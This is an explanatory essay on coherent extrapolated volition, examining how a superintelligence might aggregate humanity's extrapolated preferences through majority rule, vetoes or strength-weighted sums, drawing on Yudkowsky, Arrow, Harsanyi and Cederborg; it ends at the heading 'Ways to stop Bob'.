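# Vetoes, Majority Rule and Shared Allocation in Coherent Extrapolated Volition

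## What is coherent extrapolated volition, and why does it need a rule for disagreement?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a goal that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The machine would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and act on that. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that programmers should not write their own moral principles into such a machine, because they might get the principles wrong and leave everyone stuck with the mistake. He wrote the essay for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

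Better-informed people may still want different things. The machine then needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision. A majority could decide, or strong wishes could outweigh weak ones. Small groups could hold vetoes. Delegates could bargain on everyone's behalf, or each person could receive a separate share of the future to run as they liked. Each rule gives some people more power and leaves others more vulnerable. Animal welfare is a hard test because animals have no vote in Yudkowsky's version. Their fate depends on how the rule weighs the people who care about them against those who don't or who want the opposite.

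### One person's volition

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man called Fred and two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there. A helper who knows the diamond is in box B would not help Fred by obeying him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and says that his volition is for box B because he wants the diamond. Extrapolating Fred's volition means using a model of his mind and facts he lacks to work out what he would choose if he knew those facts.

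In this example, the extrapolated Fred differs from the real one only in knowing one more fact, and few people would object to that correction. In a second example, Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. His real motive is that he hates Steve. Yet Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred would look back on the plan with horror, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This correction goes further than the first because it changes a desire, and the only justification is that Fred's other desires condemn it.

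A later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* in the online reference work Arbital, lists three directions of extrapolation: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. It acknowledges that self-control raises the further question of which parts of a person should control the others.

How far should anyone trust such a guess? Yudkowsky offered three measures, which he called ad hoc:

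- **Spread** is unpredictability. If Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute, his volition about bananas is spread out.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Fred would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't.
- **Distance** is the difficulty of explaining the volition to the person as he is today. Fred would accept the point about box B at once, which makes the distance short. A medium distance takes long education and argument before the conclusion looks obvious. At long distance the present Fred would find his own extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

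If spread and muddle grow too large, the machine is supposed to stop guessing and either shut down or leave the problem pending and call a programmer.

### From one person to everyone

CEV applies this procedure to all living people. It also models how they would influence one another, because people form their views through contact with others. Yudkowsky describes this as what we would want if we "had grown up farther together". The beings whose volitions go into the calculation are called the extrapolation base, and who should be included is a separate dispute.

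The machine then looks for coherence, which Yudkowsky defined as strong agreement, not countered by strong disagreement, between many extrapolated volitions that have little muddle or spread on the matter. Coherence rises as more people agree, and as they hold the wish with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. An intense minority might therefore offset a lukewarm majority. It should also take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

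Yudkowsky saw reason to expect agreement because he thought many quarrels rest on errors of fact, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would disown if they could. He also argued that the wishes of groups that hate each other, such as Belfast's Catholics and Protestants, cancel out, whereas the goodwill that Gandhi and Martin Luther King felt towards everyone adds up. This is an analogy with no evidence behind it, and it works best for feuds between two sides. It does little to reassure a small group that everybody else dislikes, because nothing cancels out that dislike. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent, and said that the procedure must not manufacture an answer in that case.

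### Leaving disagreement alone

Under CEV, a superintelligence's first response to disagreement is restraint. Arbital contrasts pizza toppings with paperclips, the stock example of a worthless goal that a badly designed AI might pursue at humanity's expense. On reflection, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but they would still want different pizza toppings. So the superintelligence should prevent the paperclips and let people choose their own pizza. In a remark included in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky similarly explains "coherent" as an instruction to act only on the parts where people agree and to hold acceptable options open elsewhere, not as a prediction that they will agree.

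This is a good answer for pizza, because one diner's pineapple doesn't affect the next diner. But in many disagreements, what one side does affects the other. Two groups may want the same forest, one to keep it and one to cut it down. If the superintelligence stays out, whoever has the means to cut the forest down can do so. People may also disagree about whether anyone should be free to create sentient beings and hurt them, and if the superintelligence doesn't take sides, those who want to do this can. Staying out always produces some result, and that result suits some people better than others. What happens if the rule selects nothing is called the default outcome.

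A reader makes this point in a comment under the Arbital article. Suppose someone became dictator of the world tomorrow and wanted to treat everyone decently. They could divide all resources equally among living humans, or they could do nothing. People could fairly object to either choice. The commenter grants that great wealth would ease the conflict for anyone who just wants a happy, normal life, but not for people with preferences about the world at large, since fulfilling any of those preferences takes resources that someone else had plans for.

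In the article's own account of helping a group, the helper does more than hold back. In its example, two people ask for juice and the helper can carry only one kind. The helper should bring a kind that both like, if one exists. Otherwise the helper should find a kind that one person likes and the other feels lukewarm about, and flip a coin "or something" to decide who wins. Both the coin flip and the search for such a juice are aggregation rules, and the search also requires comparing how much each person cares.

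Even an AI that holds back when people disagree needs a rule for disagreement. Hardly any wish is unanimous among eight billion people, so someone has to specify how much dissent, and how intense, should stop the AI from acting.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) divides the designer's choices into three: standing (whose views count), measurement (how the machine finds out what those views are), and aggregation (how it combines them). Baum insists that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out", and Yudkowsky had conceded in 2004 that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." A process can change its membership or voting rule, but it has to make the first such change using the membership and rule it began with. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men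 voted to give it to them.

On this scheme, extrapolation is one way of measuring a person's values. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A machine could infer from her driving that she values speed, or from her stated views on how people should drive that she values saving energy. Her extrapolated volition would be another measurement, and Baum doubts that it must be a better one. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned his way to the view that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum counts this as a case where reflection made someone's ethics worse. A defender of CEV could fairly reply that Baum is assuming what he needs to show, since common sense might be wrong. Even so, the example shows that more thought need not bring a person's views closer to everyone else's, and CEV relies on reflection having that effect fairly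 often.

As Baum notes, aggregation is unnecessary only where the measured views agree. Otherwise the designer has to choose how to combine them, and a small example shows how much the result depends on that choice. Three people, X, Y and Z, must decide whether to use a valley for a forest, an observatory or a town. Their rankings of these projects follow a pattern that Baum takes from the eighteenth-century theorist Condorcet; the valley and the numbers are invented. Each number is the value of an outcome to one person, on a scale that all three share.

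| | Forest | Observatory | Town | Valley left empty | X's orchard stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Y | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

A ranking records only the order in which a person places the outcomes. X ranks the forest first, the observatory second and the town third. If the three people vote on two projects at a time, the forest beats the observatory by two votes to one, the observatory beats the town, and the town beats the forest. Each project loses to another, so pairwise voting produces no winner.

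Strength of preference is how much a person cares about getting one outcome instead of another. X prefers the observatory to the town by one point, while Z prefers the town to the observatory by nine. Adding up the columns gives the town 17 points and the other two projects 10 each, which breaks the circle. This requires a scale on which one point means the same for X as for Z, and a ranking doesn't provide one.

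Now suppose that if nobody decides anything, the valley stays empty by default. The town leaves all three people better off than this default, so it is a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, by their own preferences. The forest is not a Pareto improvement because Y would rather have the empty valley, and neither is the observatory, because Z would.

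But suppose that X already grows apples in the valley and will continue unless the group decides otherwise. The default is now worth 5 to X, and building the town would leave X two points worse off. None of the projects is a Pareto improvement any longer. A designer who acts only on Pareto improvements builds the town in the first case but keeps the orchard in the second, although nobody's opinion of the three projects has changed. A designer who adds up the strengths of people's preferences builds the town in both cases, over X's objection in the second. Under the rule "do nothing unless everyone gains", X keeps the valley here because X already has it, so the rule is less neutral than it sounds.

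### The status of the proposal

The 2004 essay is an odd blueprint, because Yudkowsky said in it that the text was already obsolete two days after he wrote it. He had come to think that he was confusing a description of a good society, which he called a "Nice Place to Live", with an initial dynamic. The initial dynamic is the process that the superintelligence runs first to find out what process people would want in its place. The replacement might be a legislature, a constitution, a different AI, or something else that isn't an AI.

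Yudkowsky moved the rules about coherence out of the initial dynamic and into the description of the good society, though he allowed that they might return if they did not get in the way. He worried that if people could replace the starting rules only by broad compromise, the programmers' first guess might last forever. He had therefore demoted the 2004 definition of coherence before the essay came out, so it is a mistake to cite it as CEV's settled aggregation rule.

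The freedom to rewrite the rule does not answer Baum's objection, because the first rewrite also needs a rule. Yudkowsky accepted that the programmers choose the starting point, and that different acceptable starting points might lead to different final rules. He thought this was tolerable as long as people ended up with a good outcome. Someone who expects to be in the losing minority in the first round has less reason to accept it.

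Yudkowsky's later statements treat CEV as a more distant goal. Arbital presents it as a target for perhaps a second advanced AI, after a first one that carries out limited tasks. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* calls it unworkable on a first attempt, because what the AI would have to learn is too strange and complicated to teach without a trial run. In a note he added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that it probably "wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing" CEV, even with a long time to deliberate.

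Yudkowsky has not abandoned the idea, though. *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers CEV as an attempt at an answer. It suggests that where people disagree fundamentally, the AI could fall back on principles they share about how to settle disagreements. It also calls the question of whom to align AI to moot for now, because nobody can yet put any particular goal into an AI.

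No existing system implements CEV. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, survey how developers steer current models: they filter harmful material, train models to refuse certain requests, train them on human rankings of answers, and have them criticise their own output against written principles. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, points out that when human raters disagree about which of two answers is better, a method that reduces their judgments to a single score is already combining preferences, whether or not its designers think of it that way. The raters have expressed those judgments about particular outputs, whereas CEV would need the judgments people would reach after an improvement that nobody knows how to carry out. *Position* (2026), a paper on which human values AI should follow, objects that CEV requires a solution to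 "the whole extrapolation problem".

The arguments over aggregation rules are therefore about designs and hypothetical populations. They can show what a rule would permit if, say, one person in a hundred held a certain wish, but nobody has measured how many people would still hold that wish after extrapolation.

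## What happens if a majority decides?

Majority rule is the obvious first candidate. Where people disagree, the superintelligence does what more of them want. Coherence, as Yudkowsky described it, also depends on how strongly people feel, so a strong preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might offset a weaker one held by 60 per cent. But he gave no formula for weighing strength against numbers, and his account of how CEV might go wrong has large groups outvoting small ones. Majority rule also has a better theoretical case than most of its rivals.

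### The case for counting heads

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May set four conditions for a rule that decides a vote between two options. The rule must give a result however people vote (universal domain). Only the number of votes on each side may matter, not who cast them (anonymity). If every voter switches sides, the result must switch too, so that the rule favours neither option (neutrality). Gaining votes must never hurt an option, and one extra vote must break a tie in its favour (positive responsiveness). May proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets all four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains the result in detail.

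Suppose a hundred people split fifty-fifty. If they all switched sides, the split would still be fifty-fifty, so anonymity requires the same result, while neutrality requires the opposite result. Only a tie satisfies both. If one voter then changes sides, that voter's new side wins, and gaining more votes can't make it lose.

This proof still holds for extrapolated preferences, because a vote can record them as easily as present ones. It is an open question whether a designer should want the four conditions. Yudkowsky gave up neutrality when he made it easier to prevent something than to bring it about. Juries do the same when they presume innocence, and a presumption against drastic change seems at least as reasonable for a superintelligence. May's proof also covers only two options. Later theorists have extended it to more, but majority voting then has further problems.

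Majority rule gives each voter the highest chance of being on the winning side if everyone is equally likely to favour either option. This result is named after the political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor. Among three people who vote independently, each has a 75 per cent chance of being on the winning side under majority rule, compared with 62.5 per cent if change required unanimity. The chance under majority rule approaches 50 per cent as the group grows, and with eight billion independent voters it exceeds one half by less than one in a hundred thousand.

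The even odds apply only to someone who doesn't know which side she will be on. Many people do know, or could guess, and extrapolating everyone's wishes would reveal which side each person is on. The theorem also assumes that every voter has the same stake. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that when stakes differ, total satisfaction is highest if votes are weighted in proportion to what each voter stands to gain or lose, rather than counted equally as under majority rule.

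Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, concerns questions with a correct answer. Suppose each juror has the same better-than-even chance of judging a defendant correctly, and the jurors err independently. A majority is then more likely to be right than any single juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of a three-person jury is right about 65 per cent of the time, and the majority of a 101-person jury about 98 per cent. If each juror does worse than a coin toss, the majority of a large jury is almost certain to be wrong.

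Extrapolation should make voters more competent, at least about facts, because it supplies knowledge they lack. But it would also make them much less independent. One machine would give everyone the same information and model everyone by the same methods, and CEV deliberately lets people's views influence one another. If the method has a bias, all eight billion extrapolated people would share it, and counting all their votes would be little better than counting a few.

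The jury theorem also assumes that there is a right answer for the majority to find. The philosopher Walter Horn (2025) argues in *Before and After Epistemic Democracy* that voters express what they want rather than identify a right answer, and that democracy is valuable because it tries to satisfy those wants. CEV fits Horn's account better than Condorcet's, since Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that there was a single moral theory for everyone to discover. A LessWrong contributor, lukeprog (2011), imagines in *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* an extrapolation in which people's beliefs converge but their preferences don't. If that happens, the machine will have settled the factual disputes, where the jury theorem would have helped, before anyone votes.

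Horn traces the decline of his older view of democracy partly to two objections that the political scientist William Riker made in 1982. Riker argued that majorities may have no consistent will and may commit atrocities if they lack constitutional checks. Both objections apply to CEV.

### Majorities without a consistent will

Ann, Ben and Carla have one unit of a resource to divide, and each wants as much of it as possible. They start from (1/2, 1/2, 0), which gives Ann and Ben half each and Carla nothing. Carla offers Ann (2/3, 0, 1/3), and the two of them outvote Ben. Ben then proposes (0, 1/3, 2/3), which passes because he and Carla both prefer it. But Ann and Ben would both get more from (1/2, 1/2, 0), so they vote to return to it, and the cycle repeats.

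An equal split loses too, because any two of them can vote to share the third person's portion. Every possible division loses to some other division. If the machine held a vote between two of these three proposals and then put the winner against the third, the third would always win, so whoever set the order would decide who got what.

The earlier valley example also produced a cycle, but there the three people had different tastes. Here Ann, Ben and Carla all want the same thing, and nobody is mistaken about anything. More knowledge and longer thought wouldn't end the cycle unless they also made the three care about fairness.

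Cycles aren't inevitable. They would be common in a large electorate with many options if every possible set of rankings were equally likely, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. The economist Duncan Black found a case in which they can't occur. Suppose the options lie along a line, like tax rates from low to high, and each person likes an option less the farther it is from their favourite. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite then beats every other option. Some theorists think that discussion leads people to see an issue along one such line, and experiments with deliberative opinion polls fit this idea. Extrapolating people who "had grown up farther together" might have a similar effect on some questions. It would help less with dividing resources among people who each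 want more.

Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the difficulty extends well beyond majority voting. He wanted a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into one complete group ranking without cycles, and he set three further conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must prefer it too. The group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. And no one may be a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can satisfy all these requirements. Majority voting on two options at a time can produce cycles, but it meets the other requirements.

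For CEV, Arrow's theorem rules out a machine that receives only rankings, accepts any set of them, and always produces a complete, consistent group ranking that meets Arrow's conditions. Extrapolated people might have similar enough rankings to avoid the problem. The machine could also leave gaps in the group ranking and take no action where they occur, which is close to the restraint Yudkowsky recommended. Or it could use more information than rankings contain.

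lukeprog proposed to use more information. He argued that brains encode preferences in a natural unit, nerve impulses per second, so a machine could measure how much a person cares and Arrow's theorem would no longer be an obstacle. In a comment, Wei Dai replied that economists already measure strength of preference within one person, and that the unsolved problem is how to combine the measurements of different people. He thought it "morally indefensible" to let the brain's own internal scale settle that. Wei Dai had a theorem on his side. The economist Amartya Sen had proved in 1970 that measuring each person's preferences more finely doesn't escape Arrow's result unless the measurements are comparable between people.

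### A majority that agrees about everything

Theorists who accept that majority preferences can form a cycle often still insist that an option should win if it would beat every other option in a one-on-one election. This is the Condorcet criterion, as stated in *Voting Theory Introduction* (Garrabrant, 2022).

Scott Garrabrant later proposed a version of the criterion that includes lotteries. In his example, three people each want to be leader. Suppose each values leading at 1, having no leader at 0.2, and living under one of the others at 0. Having no leader beats each candidate by two votes to one, so the ordinary criterion selects it. But all three would prefer to choose the leader at random, which gives each an expected value of one third. Under the lottery version, an option is guaranteed to win only if it beats every lottery as well as every other option, so having no leader is no longer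 guaranteed to win.

Thomas Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (January 2025) describes a case in which both versions give a terrible result. It imagines a solid majority of 51 per cent, whose members all rank the outcomes in the same way. Other things being equal, they think it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible, so their favourite future includes that harm. This future gets 51 per cent of the vote against any other future, and it also beats every lottery, because these voters can't do better than the certainty of their favourite. Any rule that meets either criterion must therefore select it.

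A majority can impose a harm even if it cares very little about the outcome. Suppose that in a group of a hundred, 51 people would each gain one point from the harm and the other 49 would each lose a thousand. The harm still passes by 51 votes to 49, although the group loses 49,000 points and gains only 51.

Part of the conclusion still holds if the majority is less united. Suppose the 51 per cent disagree about everything else, but each of them prefers any given future with the harm to the same future without it. Every harmless future then loses a one-on-one vote to the same future with the harm added, so no harmless future can satisfy the Condorcet criterion. But disagreement can produce a cycle, in which case the criterion requires nothing and the outcome depends on the rest of the voting rule. That gives a minority some hope. When Ann and Ben left Carla with nothing, she could tempt Ann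 away with a better offer, whereas a solid majority has no member who could be tempted away. Riker's two objections therefore partly offset each other, because the cycles that make a majority incoherent also give its victims a chance to break it up.

Some AI researchers regard the same majoritarian property as an advantage. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, a 2025 paper, proposes a new way to combine human judgments when developers train current models. A maximal lottery is a random draw over the options, with odds set so that no other draw would defeat it in a majority vote. Each of the three proposals put to Ann, Ben and Carla would have a one-in-three chance. The paper lists support for majority preferences among the method's merits. That is sensible enough for choosing between a chatbot's answers, since the outvoted raters merely get an answer they like less. But when a solid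 majority exists, the draw is certain to pick its favourite, so the randomness doesn't protect the minority.

Majority rule keeps small factions out of power. If one person in a hundred wants everyone else to suffer and the rest are united against it, that 1 per cent loses every vote. The outcome for animals depends heavily on whether most people sympathise with them. A majority that cared slightly about animals could protect them from a small, passionate opposition, but a majority that slightly preferred cheap meat could override a large minority that cared about little besides animals.

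### Why real majorities hold back

In ordinary politics, a majority as lukewarm as Cederborg's would leave the minority alone. As Cederborg points out, persecuting nearly half the population could start a civil war, and people who barely want something won't risk that to get it. They would also need soldiers and police to carry out the persecution, and some would refuse. Coalitions shift, so this year's winners may need the losers' votes on another issue next year. Courts can strike down a law, and voters can remove a government. Riker thought elections were useful mainly for voting out incumbents, and he relied on individual rights to limit what the winners did between elections.

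An all-powerful machine that carried out the majority's wishes would remove most of these checks. Nobody could resist it, and it would need no human accomplices. A court could stop it only if its designers had made it obey courts, which would itself limit majority rule. There might be no later election at which to reverse the decision. The machine would also already know how everyone would vote, so the majority would be certain to win and would have no need to bargain to avoid losing.

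Cederborg also conjectures that extrapolation may make solid majorities a more serious concern than in ordinary politics, especially if many people value having the same values as the majority. He doesn't estimate how many extrapolated people would want to hurt others, but his argument doesn't need an estimate because it concerns what the rule would permit if they did. The argument applies to designs that only count how many people are on each side. It doesn't apply directly to the 2004 account of coherence, under which 49 per cent who strongly object should be able to block 51 per cent who hardly care.

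### Would a majority restrain itself?

Extrapolation might remove the wish to harm before anyone counts the votes. It removed Fred's plan to kill Steve, and a faint wish seems easier to remove than a murderous one. People who think it would be nice to see others suffer might change their minds once they understood what the suffering was like. But Fred already believed that hatred never justifies killing, so extrapolation could build on that belief. Someone who believes that heretics deserve to suffer may have no such conviction, and further thought could just as well make the belief more consistent. Yudkowsky guessed that most people long to be better than they are, but he called this guess "worthless reasoning" because it rested on intuition.

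Yudkowsky also asked what would happen if only 20 per cent of people were nice. Ordinary selfishness would stop the other 80 per cent from voting to torment themselves. But they might let anyone with computing power use it however they liked, "including creating innocent sentients and torturing them". The victims would have no vote, and only the nice 20 per cent of voters would mind. The 80 per cent might also take away the minority's votes or have them turned into selfish people too, and Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it. His example is easier to believe than Cederborg's because most of the majority need only be indifferent. The position of its victims is also closer to that of animals.

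A majority might instead choose to limit its own power. Yudkowsky expected that whatever replaced CEV's initial dynamic would have a built-in bill of rights, perhaps one that later generations could never repeal. He refused to put one in at the start because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. People who may be outvoted one day have a selfish reason to want such limits, but members of a majority that knows it will win every vote don't. They would have to restrain themselves out of decency, which the appeal to extrapolation also relies on.

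Yudkowsky also challenged the assumption that majority power is always bad. Some readers wanted each person's extrapolated volition to govern only that person, and he asked them whether they were sure they didn't want "a tyranny of the 95% majority". He had in mind infants and people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease. A six-month-old doesn't want to become an adult human, but its parents want that for it. A machine that followed only the infant's own desires might turn it into something very strange, and most people would want to stop that.

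This is a good argument against making consent the only test, but it gives much less support to a majority that overrules competent adults. People overrule an infant for its own sake, and the infant has no considered view of the matter, whereas the 49 per cent in Cederborg's example understand what the majority wants to do to them and object. Yudkowsky didn't claim to have settled where to draw the line. He acknowledged that he might turn out to be among the 5 per cent whose philosophy forbids all such interference, in which case he would have thrown away his one chance to free humanity.

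## What happens if strong preferences outweigh weak ones?

A rule that adds up how much people care would stop the persecution that majority rule allows. In the earlier example, the harm that passed by 51 votes to 49 would lose by 49,000 points to 51. Yudkowsky wanted coherence to work roughly this way, so that a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

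### The break-even point

The simplest way to make that example exact is to multiply the size of each group by how much each member cares. The 10 per cent then outweigh the 60 per cent if each of them cares more than 6 times as much as each opponent. The remaining 30 per cent have no preference, so they add nothing to either side. In general, the ratio must be greater than the opposing share divided by the minority's share. If 1 per cent of humanity is opposed by everyone else, each member of that minority must care more than 99 times as much as each opponent.

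A muddled majority preference is easier to outweigh. If the machine counted it at half its strength because of the muddle, the 10 per cent would need to care only 3 times as much.

Yudkowsky wrote only that the minority might "counter" the majority. If it does, the two preferences cancel, the machine does nothing, and everyone gets the default outcome. Under a rule that adds up the strengths of preferences, the 10 per cent get what they want. The difference is small if the minority wants to be left alone, but large if it wants something done to other people.

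Adding up preferences by strength ignores what the preferences are about. Suppose 1 per cent of people would each gain 1,000 points from making everyone else miserable, and the others would each lose 10. For every 100 people, the gains total 1,000 points and the losses 990, so the preference for misery wins. Real victims would presumably lose far more than 10 points each, and a tiny group of persecutors could then win only by caring about the cruelty vastly more than each victim cared about escaping it. This is somewhat reassuring, and Arbital uses similar reasoning when it suggests that a small group strongly opposed to hurting animals could prevent it. But this reasoning depends on a scale that measures both sides' preferences in the same units.

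### Comparing strengths between people

Economists can measure the relative strength of one person's preferences by offering that person gambles. In the earlier valley example, X valued the forest at 6, the observatory at 4 and the town at 3. An economist could offer X a choice between the observatory for certain and a gamble that yields either the forest or the town. If X is indifferent when the forest has a one-in-three chance, X's value for the observatory is a third of the way up from the town to the forest. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if someone's choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, numbers of this kind, which economists call utilities, represent all of those choices.

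The unit remains arbitrary, as it is for temperature. Utilities of 60, 40 and 30 would describe X's choices just as well as 6, 4 and 3. The choice of unit doesn't matter while X is alone, but it can change the result of a sum even when nobody's preferences change. With the original numbers, the town won with 17 points against 10 for each of the other projects. Multiplying X's numbers by ten makes the forest win, with 64 points against 46 for the observatory and 44 for the town. Dividing Z's numbers by ten instead makes the observatory win, with 9.1 against 8 for the town and 7.3 for the forest.

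People nevertheless compare strengths all the time, as when a parent judges which child wants the window seat more. Coakley (2015), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, argues that such comparisons are hard to know rather than impossible. If so, a machine that could read brains would do better than any parent. But Coakley also discusses the sceptical worry that the facts about an individual fit a range of numbers, and reading brains wouldn't obviously remove that worry. A complete record of X's choices would still fit both sets of utilities.

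A shared unit would have to come from something besides choices. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng uses Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. One could count these increments and treat them as equal across people. This might work for happiness, but many of the wishes CEV would have to combine are about something else. A woman may want a forest to survive long after her death, and counting the increments in her happiness won't show how much she wants it.

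### Harsanyi's theorem

Even if preference strengths can be measured in a shared unit, the machine still needs a reason to add them up. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all took adding for granted. The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for it in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955).

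Harsanyi's aggregation theorem applies when each person's preferences over gambles, and the group's, are consistent in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Under these conditions, the group's utility for any outcome is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, plus perhaps a constant. If the group must also side with anyone whose preference nobody else opposes, every weight is positive.

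The third assumption means that the group's utility can depend only on the members' utilities. If a coin toss decides between two outcomes, each member's utility for the toss is halfway between their utilities for those outcomes, and the group's utility for the toss must also be halfway between its utilities for them. A formula that always preserves halfway points can't contain squares or products of the members' utilities, so it must be a weighted sum.

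The theorem doesn't determine the weights. All three results in the valley are weighted sums, so the theorem permits all of them. Doubling X's utilities and halving X's weight leaves the sum unchanged, so "equal weights" has no meaning until the units are fixed. Harsanyi thought that whether the weights had an objective basis depended on how much factual information about individuals was available. Extrapolation might provide more of this information, but it would still leave open which facts determine the units.

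The second assumption, that a group's preferences should obey the same conditions as an individual's, can also be disputed. In Arbital's example, a helper flips a coin to choose between two people's favourite juices. If the group values the two results equally, Harsanyi's conditions make the toss as good as either result, so favouring the same person every time would be no worse. Anyone who prefers the toss because it is fairer has to reject the assumption.

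### Giving everyone an equal say

If nobody can discover a common unit, a designer might choose one on grounds of fairness. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) compare several ways to do this. They focus mainly on one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but also present the methods as ways to combine different people's utilities. They judge each method by whether it gives every theory or person an "equal say".

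Range scaling rescales each person's utilities so that their worst outcome is worth 0 and their best 1. Of the valley's three projects, the town then scores 1.75 points, the observatory 1.33 and the forest 1.22. The town still wins, but by less than before, because Z's strong feelings no longer count for more than anyone else's.

Variance scaling uses all the outcomes, not just the extremes. A person's variance is the average squared distance of their utilities from their own mean. The machine rescales everyone's utilities so that each person's variance is 1. Statisticians do the same when they convert exam marks in different subjects into standard scores. The town also wins under this method.

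Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors prefer variance scaling and give two arguments for it. In the first, everyone starts out indifferent between all outcomes, and their preferences may move the same distance away from indifference. If distance is measured in a straight line, everyone's preferences end up with equal variance. Other measures of distance lead to other methods, including range scaling, so this argument isn't decisive. The second argument is based on the idea of voting power. It concerns how much a person could expect to gain from a slight increase in their influence, counting both the chance of changing the decision and the value of the change to them. Under some assumptions about ignorance of what others want, only variance scaling makes this expected gain equal for everyone.

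They also give a counterexample to range scaling. Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. She gives 1 per cent to a theory that sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, and forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. Range scaling makes the lie as bad on the second theory as the ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so Sophie must tell the truth, and would have to even if she gave the second theory only a one-in-a-hundred-million chance.

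### Bob and his one outcome

Variance scaling may also give single-minded people too much influence. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg imagines a superintelligence that knows everyone's utilities perfectly, rescales them to equal variance, and maximises the sum. One person, Bob, cares about only one outcome and regards all others as equally worthless. Cederborg argues that Bob would get his way against billions of ordinary people, even if his outcome were the worst possible one for them.

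He makes the argument in words, but a simplified calculation with invented preferences shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there are N possible outcomes, and Bob gives his favourite a utility of 1 and the rest 0.

- Bob's mean is 1/N, and his variance is (N − 1)/N².
- The machine divides his utilities by the square root of that variance. The gap between his favourite and everything else becomes N/√(N − 1), which is close to √N when N is large.
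- An ordinary person likes half the outcomes, at +1, and dislikes the other half, at −1. The variance is already 1, so the gap stays at 2.

Suppose that n ordinary people all dislike Bob's outcome and all like some alternative. Choosing the alternative gives them 2n more points in total and Bob about √N fewer. Bob therefore wins once √N exceeds 2n, or N exceeds about 4n². Against a thousand opponents he needs about four million outcomes. Against eight billion he needs about 256 billion billion, which 68 independent yes-or-no questions about the future are enough to distinguish. Giving the ordinary people more finely graded preferences raises the threshold somewhat but doesn't remove the problem.

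Cederborg says two other methods from the same paper also fail. One equalises the average difference between pairs of outcomes, and the other equalises the average distance from a person's median outcome. Both are worse than variance scaling in this example.

| What the machine equalises | Bob's gap | Ordinary person's gap | Bob outvotes n opponents when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | about √N | 2 | N exceeds about 4n² |
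| Average difference between pairs | about N/2 | 2 | N exceeds about 4n |
| Average distance from the median | N | 2 | N exceeds 2n |
| Range | 1 | 1 | never |

Perhaps nobody is quite like Bob, but less extreme cases work the same way. Someone who likes one outcome in a million and is indifferent among the rest has a gap of about 1,000 after variance scaling, enough to outvote almost 500 ordinary opponents. A second Bob with a different favourite would not cancel the first. Both favourites would beat every other outcome, and everyone else could only choose between those two.

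Bob's power comes from how the machine measures variance. Ordinary people have many outcomes close to their best and many close to their worst. Cederborg's example is Steve, who wants a world full of pleasant lives and would be almost as happy if some details were different. Each extra variation that Steve likes or dislikes adds to his variance and uses up some of his influence. Bob doesn't care about these variations, so all his influence goes to one outcome.

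Cederborg thinks the problem hardly arises in the cases Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors mainly considered. A person unsure which moral theory is right usually chooses among a few actions, whereas a superintelligence could choose among an enormous number of futures.

### Ways to stop Bob

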